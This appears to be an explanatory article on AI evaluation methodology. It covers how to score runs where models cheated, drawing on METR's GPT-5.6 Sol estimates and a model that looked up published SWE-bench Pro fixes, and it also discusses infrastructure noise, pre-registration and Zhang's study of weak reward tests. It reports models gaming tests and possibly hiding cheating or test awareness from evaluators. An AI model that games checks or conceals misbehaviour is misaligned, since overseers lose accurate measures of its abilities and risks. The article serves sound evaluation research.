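METR's intervals account for random variation in the choice of tasks and runs, but not for uncertainty about how to score cheating. That is why the standard rule's interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other estimates.

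A smaller example shows what each rule assumes. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks once each, with five honest passes, three honest failures and two disputed runs. Its score is 50% if the disputed runs count as failures, 70% if they count as successes and 62.5% (five out of eight) if the evaluator drops them. If q is the chance that the model would have passed a disputed task honestly, its expected honest score is:

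(5 + 2q) / 10

Counting the disputed runs as failures sets q to 0%, and counting them as successes sets it to 100%. Dropping them amounts to assuming that the model would have done as well on the disputed tasks as on the others, which sets q to 62.5%.

The standard rule makes sense if the score is meant to measure how often a model completes tasks without cheating. But the score is likely to underestimate what the model could do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it legitimately. A safety evaluator may consider an underestimate more dangerous than an overestimate. The score can still be too high if reviewers miss some of the cheating.

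### Closing the loophole and running the test again

Evaluators can measure a model's honest performance by removing the opportunity to cheat. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did this with SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 Max had scored 87.1%, but an auditing agent found that the model had looked up the published fix in 63% of its successful runs. After Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the model scored 73.0%.

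That result makes it possible to check the three rules. They can be applied to the original score by assuming that the model looked up fixes only in runs that passed:

| Runs with a looked-up fix | Score |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 32.2% |
| Dropped | 71.4% |
| Counted as successes | 87.1% |
| Loophole closed, new runs | 73.0% |

Dropping the runs came closest. This method assumes that the model would honestly solve the tasks it had previously looked up at the same rate as the rest. If the other results stayed the same, that was nearly true, because the model honestly solved about 74% of those tasks and 71.4% of the rest. The comparison is rough because the auditing agent may have made mistakes and the internet restrictions may also have blocked legitimate help. Dan and colleagues got a similar figure, 68%, when they blocked GitHub.

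Closing the loophole also affects some models more than others. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, which widened its gap with Opus from 12 points to 19.

### When dropping runs is harmless

Dropping runs leaves a score unbiased only if the dropped runs would have succeeded as often as the rest. Imagine a benchmark of 50 easy tasks, which a model honestly passes 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it passes 20% of the time. Its honest score is 55%. Now let it cheat on 40 tasks:

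| Tasks on which the model cheats | Counted as failures | Dropped | Counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy and 20 hard | 33% | 55% | 73% |
| 40 hard | 47% | 78% | 87% |

Dropping the runs in which the model cheated gives an accurate score if cheating is unrelated to task difficulty. If the model cheats only on hard tasks, dropping those runs leaves mostly easy tasks and raises the score by 23 points, so counting the runs as failures is more accurate.

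METR's method partly guards against this because it predicts success from task length. If a model simply cheats more on long tasks, dropping the runs where it cheated makes the curve less certain without necessarily biasing it. But if, among tasks of the same length, it cheats on the ones it finds hardest, the estimate will be too high.

When METR dropped GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, it had no data left on several informative long tasks. A strong model's time horizon depends mainly on such tasks, and the suite has few of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

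The empty tasks also suggest that the rate of cheating depended on the task. If a model cheated at random in half of its runs, it would cheat in all six runs on only 1.6% of tasks. Cheating must therefore have been very common on long tasks or concentrated on particular ones.

ErnestScribbler found that discarding failed human attempts, as METR does, can cause the same kind of bias, because people are more likely to give up when a task is taking them a long time.

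### What METR concluded without a reliable estimate

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, based on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore did not expect the model to make fully automated AI research possible, or to meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for classifying dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also puts the model below the lower threshold, High.

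The time horizon had played a larger part in an earlier evaluation. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, METR supported a finding of low risk with an estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

The evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol was weaker. A trend can help predict how a new model will perform, but it can't show whether that model has jumped ahead of the trend. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was evaluating. METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR writes that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. It advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

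METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved and by OpenAI's willingness to report incidents. It would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a possible sign of such avoidance in GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, which could mean that it noticed tests less often or that it noticed them and didn't say so.

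If models hid their cheating better, reviewers would flag fewer runs and the three estimates would move closer together. The result would look more reliable even though undetected cheating was inflating all three. Low cheating rates therefore need a test of whether reviewers can detect cheating. Reported rates now vary widely. In December 2026, the safety firm Gray Swan reported rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in its own scenarios (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

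### Crashes, timeouts and memory limits

Runs lost to technical faults raise the same question. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out with command-line tools. The benchmark specifies memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had been stopping any run the moment it exceeded the specification, whereas the system behind the official leaderboard tolerated brief excesses. Anthropic tested the same Claude model under six limits, including these:

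| Resource limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | no significant difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Relaxing the memory limit to three times the specification prevented most of the crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Excluding those runs would therefore have inflated the score. Suppose 542 of 1,000 runs pass, 400 fail and 58 crash, and eight of the crashed runs would have passed with more memory. The score should be 55.0%. Counting crashes as failures gives 54.2%, while excluding them gives 57.5%.

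When the limit was removed entirely, rather than set at three times the specification, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every run saved from crashing had passed, more than half of the gain must have come from other runs. With more memory, agents could use approaches that were unavailable before. The harness had recorded those other runs as ordinary failures, so no rule for crashed runs can correct for this.

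Memory limits can also favour one model over another. On a task that involves fitting a statistical network, some models first install a large set of Python packages, which uses up the memory before they write any solution code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Dropping the crashed runs would hide the crashes caused by the first approach, although a user with more memory might never encounter them.

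The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the run stops, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels do not differ significantly. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under three points unless the setups are documented and match.

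Whether a timeout should count as a failure depends on its cause. An agent that wastes its time on a task with a deadline has failed, but one that was waiting for a slow connection to the model may not have. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the connection is slower at some hours, but has not formally measured the effect.

Evaluators often repeat a run that fails to finish. This works well if the cause was unrelated to the agent, such as a power cut. But if the agent's own approach uses too much memory, repeating the run until one finishes selects for approaches that use less. This biases the score in much the same way as dropping the crashed runs, even though every task still counts.

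Repeating an entire evaluation after a disappointing score is even riskier. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they used. An evaluator who kept the best of several attempts could raise the score by that much without any improvement in the model. Rules for repeats and exclusions are therefore more convincing if the evaluator sets them before seeing the results.

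### Runs, tasks, benchmarks and published results

When an evaluator excludes individual runs from a score, readers need to know how many were excluded for each model and task, why, and what the score would be under each reasonable way of treating them. METR published three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its summary didn't include the number of flagged runs or list the tasks left with no runs after exclusions. Readers can see that the treatment of flagged runs affects the score, but they can't check how much of the difference comes from a few tasks.

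Removing a task changes what the benchmark measures, so a task should be removed for every model or for none. Otherwise, the models are scored on different tests. This also happens when dropping runs leaves only one model with no runs on some tasks. The evaluator should list the removed tasks, give the reasons, and report each model's score with and without those tasks. The two scores can differ greatly, as they did when Kirgis and colleagues removed τ-bench's faulty tasks. METR (2026) published estimates from both the old and new versions of its suite when it revised the suite in January.

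Sometimes a benchmark has so many faulty tasks that removing them doesn't seem worthwhile. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Pro entirely for this reason, although other companies later repaired it. A company that stops using a benchmark should publish the estimated share of faulty tasks and its models' latest scores, because dropping a benchmark can also hide a poor result.

OpenAI handled this well with HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. OpenAI considers the original version close to the limit of what it can measure and recommends a newer one, but reports both. It also gives scores with and without an adjustment for length, because longer answers tend to earn more points. On the original version, GPT-5.1 scores 64.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 55.6 before the adjustment, but 50.9 and 57.0 after it.

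An evaluator can also decide not to publish a result. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record. At one point it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without estimates. A model can be missing because METR lacked the staff to test it or because testing produced no usable estimate, so a list of missing models should give the reason for each. If the missing models are mostly those too capable for the tasks, a trend line through the others will understate recent progress.

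## Pre-registered evaluation: a study of weak test suites

An evaluator who chooses exclusion rules, prompts, verifiers or metrics after seeing the scores can end up choosing the ones that give the hoped-for result, even without meaning to. Pre-registration is meant to prevent this. The researcher sets out the hypotheses, scoring rules, exclusions and analysis in a dated plan before seeing any results, and readers can later compare the published study with that plan.

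Suppose a team tries 20 changes to a prompt, none of which has any effect, and tests each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one change appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Variants tested on the same questions are not fully independent, so the real chance is usually lower, but it is still far above 5%. A paper that reports only the apparent success looks like any other paper with a significant result. Statisticians can correct for this by lowering the threshold (from 5% to 0.25% for 20 tests), but only if someone recorded how many variants the team tried.

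Medicine and psychology adopted pre-registration earlier. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) describes a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. The results were significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats. Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents are at greater risk because another run takes seconds and costs pennies, while an experiment on people is too expensive to repeat until it works.

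To show how much the choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just seen. The experiment had 2,430 versions, one for each combination of nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have picked versions that showed human-like anchoring, none at all or the reverse. Some of the spread must reflect real differences between models and questions, but reporting only three favourable models would hide those too.

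### Training on weak tests

Weak tests, like those that let wrong patches pass on SWE-bench, could do more harm in RLVR, where models are rewarded for passing the tests. Rajan, who audited such tests, had called for an experiment that trained models on weak and fixed tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a similar experiment under a registered plan.

The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 of the tasks. In five training runs the model earned a reward for passing the original tests, and in five others for passing the extra ones. Both groups of runs used the same tasks, random seeds, settings and number of training steps (400). The extra tests, which Zhang calls "hardened", replaced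 the original tests instead of being added to them, and they have faults of their own.

The main question was whether training on the weak tests would make the model worse at other tasks. Zhang measured this on 292 held-out tasks, always scored with the extra tests, and decided before collecting any data that a loss of 1.5 percentage points would matter. Under the plan, Zhang could rule out a loss that large only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval was below 1.5. Without a margin, a researcher could report "no significant difference" just because the study was too small to detect one, and a researcher who chose the margin after seeing the results could set it just above the interval's upper end.

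The weak tests rewarded 58.8% of the programs written during training, and the extra tests rewarded 50.4%, a difference of 8.37 points. On the held-out tasks, the models trained with the extra tests were only 0.20 points ahead, and the upper end of the interval was 0.75. Both groups improved on the original model by about two points, so the small gap doesn't mean that training failed in both. Judging the models by their training reward would have overstated the weak-test group's progress by about eight points.

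The difference in reward came almost entirely from false positives. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 8.8% of everything the weak-test group wrote. (Zhang in one place calls this a share of rewarded programs, but the other figures add up only if it is a share of all programs.)

The result applies to small models, short tasks and brief training. With five runs per group, the experiment could not reliably detect a loss of less than 1.5 points. Zhang registered a repeat with two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, before collecting any of their data. The upper limits for those models were also below 1.5 points. Under the plan, Zhang still had to call the DeepSeek result "mixed" because the share of rewards going to false positives had changed during training, even though the change was a decrease.

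### Why the false rewards did so little harm

Zhang trained with GRPO, using groups of eight programs per task. If a correct program and a wrong one in the same group both pass the tests, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong one over the correct one. Training did favour wrong code when every passing program in a group was wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with any passes. Even so, false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance.

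The untrained models already made the same mistakes. On nine of 11 tasks that kept producing false positives, the untrained models' accepted programs gave the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. Zhang concludes that the weak tests let existing errors through and did not teach the model new ones.

Because exploitation might take longer than 400 steps to develop, Zhang registered an 800-step experiment with the DeepSeek and Llama models. It found no growth in the share of groups where only wrong programs earned a reward. The evidence against growth is good for DeepSeek but weaker for Llama, where the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

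Zhang had also registered a prediction about where the false positives would appear. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang noted which tasks had programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 tasks identified this way, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. A developer could run this check before training and repair the worst tests first.

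The plan guarded against comparisons chosen after seeing the data. Zhang made one such comparison, which the paper labels exploratory. On 47 held-out tasks with weak original tests, the models trained on the extra tests scored 1.60 points higher, with a 90% interval from 0.37 to 2.82. Zhang then tried 106 ways of defining the group of tasks. The difference nearly always had the same sign, but after correction for this search, the p-values were between 0.09 and 0.39. With DeepSeek, the difference was in the opposite direction, at −1.39 points.

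### Which of the 2,821 accepted programs were really wrong

A program that fails the extra tests may still be correct, because the extra tests contain mistakes. In one MBPP task, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The expected answers in the extra tests came from a reference solution with a bug, so the expected answer for "Aaa" is 0 when it should be 1. Of the 102 extra tests for this task, 48 have a wrong expected answer. Another task specifies a function that accepts only whole numbers, but three of its tests use decimals as inputs.

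Zhang first planned to check a sample of the false positives by hand. Eight of the 24 verdicts in the first sample depended on faults in the tests, so Zhang declared the check void. In a second sample, later evidence overturned six of 20 verdicts. Zhang later calculated that the second check had only about a 1% chance of meeting its pass mark, and calls this a design error. Zhang then revised the plan to review all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs instead of a sample, and to require that any future check have at least an 80% chance of passing if the method was sound.

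The review used written rules for excusing a program, for example when a test was wrong, an input was invalid or the task didn't specify the answer. As Zhang found more faults in the tests and added rules, the share of programs judged truly wrong fell from 68.84% (1,942 programs) to 59.91% (1,690) and then to 47.57% (1,342).

Publishing all three figures shows readers how much the result depends on the rules. Two earlier sets of rules, both of which Zhang had approved, gave figures 12 and 21 points higher than the final one. On its own, the final figure would look precise to a hundredth of a percentage point. Its 95% interval, from 36.4% to 60.5%, accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the rules.

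Zhang had written three possible conclusions in advance, and the size of the share would decide which one the paper could use. The trail shows that each revision made the strongest conclusion, that training had rewarded real bugs, harder to reach, because a new rule could only excuse programs. The final share still supported that conclusion. However, the process did not guard against excusing too many programs. If a rule did, the true share is higher than 47.57%, and the weak tests were worse than the paper reports.

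### What to fix in advance in experiments with AI agents

In Vaccaro's template for registering such experiments, researchers first list the exact model version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of "GPT-4". They also list the full text of every prompt, the temperature and other settings, and limits on tokens, time and retries. If a judge scores the outputs, they should include its version and prompt, and explain how they will handle refusals and disagreements between judges.

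The plan must also set rules for refused, malformed or filtered responses, which a researcher can exclude, retry, count as failures or count separately. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a rule of this kind can change a result.

Researchers also have to disclose their pilot history, meaning how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts before choosing one is normal, but readers should know because the team may have chosen the prompt that gave the expected answer. If the study will check whether a result holds across several models or prompts, the plan has to list them all and the paper has to report the result for each.

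A pre-registered plan can have stages. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher will add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switch to harder questions if it is above 90%. The researcher still adapts to the data, but chooses the rule for doing so before seeing any results.

### Saying what would change a safety conclusion

The stakes are higher when a company tests whether its model could help someone make a weapon. If the score is worse than hoped, the company has a reason to decide afterwards that the test was not very informative. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting such tests, starting with benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge, and two of its 28 criteria address this problem.

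Under the first, companies would state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they set those thresholds before or after the test. In the example given, a company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would call for more testing.

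The second concerns the overall conclusion about risk. A report gets half a point for saying what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and a full point if it also says whether the company had registered this in advance. Under this wording, a company could get the full point by saying that it had not. STREAM grades only how clearly a company reports its tests, so a high mark does not mean that the tests were good or that the model is safe.

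Companies can register their plans with a trusted third party instead of publicly. In another of the paper's examples, a company sends its criteria to the British and American government institutes that test AI. Private registration matters for weapons-related tests, where a public plan could reveal dangerous details.

### Registered studies run by an AI agent

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports a series of studies measuring how well one model can find faults in another's work. Claude, working as a research agent, designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction. In the main study, the auditing model read each program eight times. It flagged 30.0% of the 110 faulty programs and 16.0% of the 150 correct ones at least once.

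In that study, a registered rule kept Dong from wrongly reporting that the auditor had nearly reached its limit. The share of faulty programs flagged rose more slowly with each reading, and a curve fitted to the results levelled off at 31.5%. But the plan allowed Dong to report a limit only if the eighth reading added less than one percentage point. It added 1.93 points, so Dong reports diminishing returns but no limit.

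The plans for two later studies required the agent to read every flag on an item that was supposed to be correct. In one study, the auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly correct reports of scientific results. Eight of those flags were right, because the agent had made mistakes when it built the reports. Without this rule, the study would have counted those eight flags as false positives.

Dong acknowledges flaws in the record of the plans. Changes to a plan were supposed to be recorded as numbered amendments before the step they affected. Two were recorded late, one at the same time as the materials it governed and the other after two pilot readings. Dong lists both as errata. More seriously, one analysis was registered a day after its result, though the registration document gave the opposite order. Dong withdrew that registration and now describes the analysis as unregistered.

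These disclosures make the rest of the record more believable, but outsiders can't yet check it. Dong plans to release the registrations and errata with a later version of the paper. No person rated any of the material. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, reviewed every report, but it was also one of the auditors the studies compared. Language models did much of the work in Zhang's study too, including writing the code and drafting the paper, but Zhang made each ruling on the disputed programs.

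### When the plan no longer fits

A model can change during a study because providers sometimes alter its behaviour without changing its name. They also withdraw old versions. Vaccaro recommends recording the date of access and keeping every input and output, so that later readers can at least see what the model did. In *Frontier Lag*, a registered audit of published AI evaluations, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found that only 18.4% of the papers examined in full included the test dates.

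A pre-registered verifier can also be wrong, in which case following the plan produces a wrong score. Zhang's plan used the extra tests to score the held-out tasks, but the review later found many faults in those tests. Zhang rescored the outputs of two of the three models, requiring programs to pass the original tests as well, and the gap between the groups changed by no more than about 0.1 points. Both ways of scoring include the extra tests, so the comparison can't show how much their faults matter.

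Some of these issues are avoidable. Before generating any programs for the main study, Dong's agent ran the reference solutions for 542 problems and excluded the two whose solutions failed the tests. Ordinary bugs can still get through. In another of Dong's studies, the auditor read the wrong program 384 times, and every automated check passed because the checks confirmed only that each condition used the same program.

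Researchers usually remedy this by logging an amendment that gives the date, the change, the reason and what they already knew. If they find a fault after seeing the results, they can report both the registered and corrected scores, and apply the correction to every model. The Princeton team did not apply its correction to every model when it first regraded CORE-Bench.

The same approach works for statistical methods. One of Dong's studies tested whether a clearer task description helped the auditor identify faults. It helped in nine of 32 cases, and the registered 95% interval for the improvement, 7.7 to 51.4 points, excluded zero. But the nine cases came from five problems, and a test that allowed for this gave a p-value of 0.06. Dong reports both results and considers the second more informative.

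### Exploration, and registration in name only

Through unplanned work, researchers find things that no plan would have included, such as DROP's missing decimals. Vaccaro replies that pre-registration restricts only what researchers may present as a planned test. They can explore freely, label what they find as exploratory and then test it in a new registered study.

It is harder to stop a researcher from running the experiment privately, finding a version that works and then registering it. Asking for the pilot history makes this riskier, but a dishonest researcher can lie about it, as Vaccaro concedes. Unlike a file on the researcher's own computer, an independent registry proves when a plan was filed, but it can't show what happened before then.

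The best protection is to register a test on something that does not exist yet. Dong cites a proposal by Thomas, Gligorić and Shah to register studies for the next language model. Nobody outside the developer can have tried prompts on a model that is not yet available. New competition problems would serve the same purpose.

Vaccaro argues that rerunning a study's published code doesn't reveal the prompts and models that the researchers tried and left out, and that few reviewers have the time or money to search for them. This is a reply to researchers who consider pre-registration unnecessary for AI because anyone can rerun a cheap experiment.

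### How common pre-registration is

Dong writes that pre-registration of evaluation protocols is only "beginning to appear" in machine learning. It is much more common in clinical research, with more than half a million studies on the US government's registry of trials.

For most published AI evaluation scores, a reader can't establish how the evaluator ran the test, let alone whether they chose the method in advance. For *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Their system does not track whether evaluators committed to a plan before a run, and leaves that to registration services.

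Official guidance does little to change this. NIST is not a regulator, so its guidance on automated benchmarks is voluntary. STREAM, which researchers wrote, is also voluntary. Vaccaro wants funders to make registration a condition of grants, as the US National Institutes of Health does for clinical trials, and conferences to ask authors who did not register a study to explain why.
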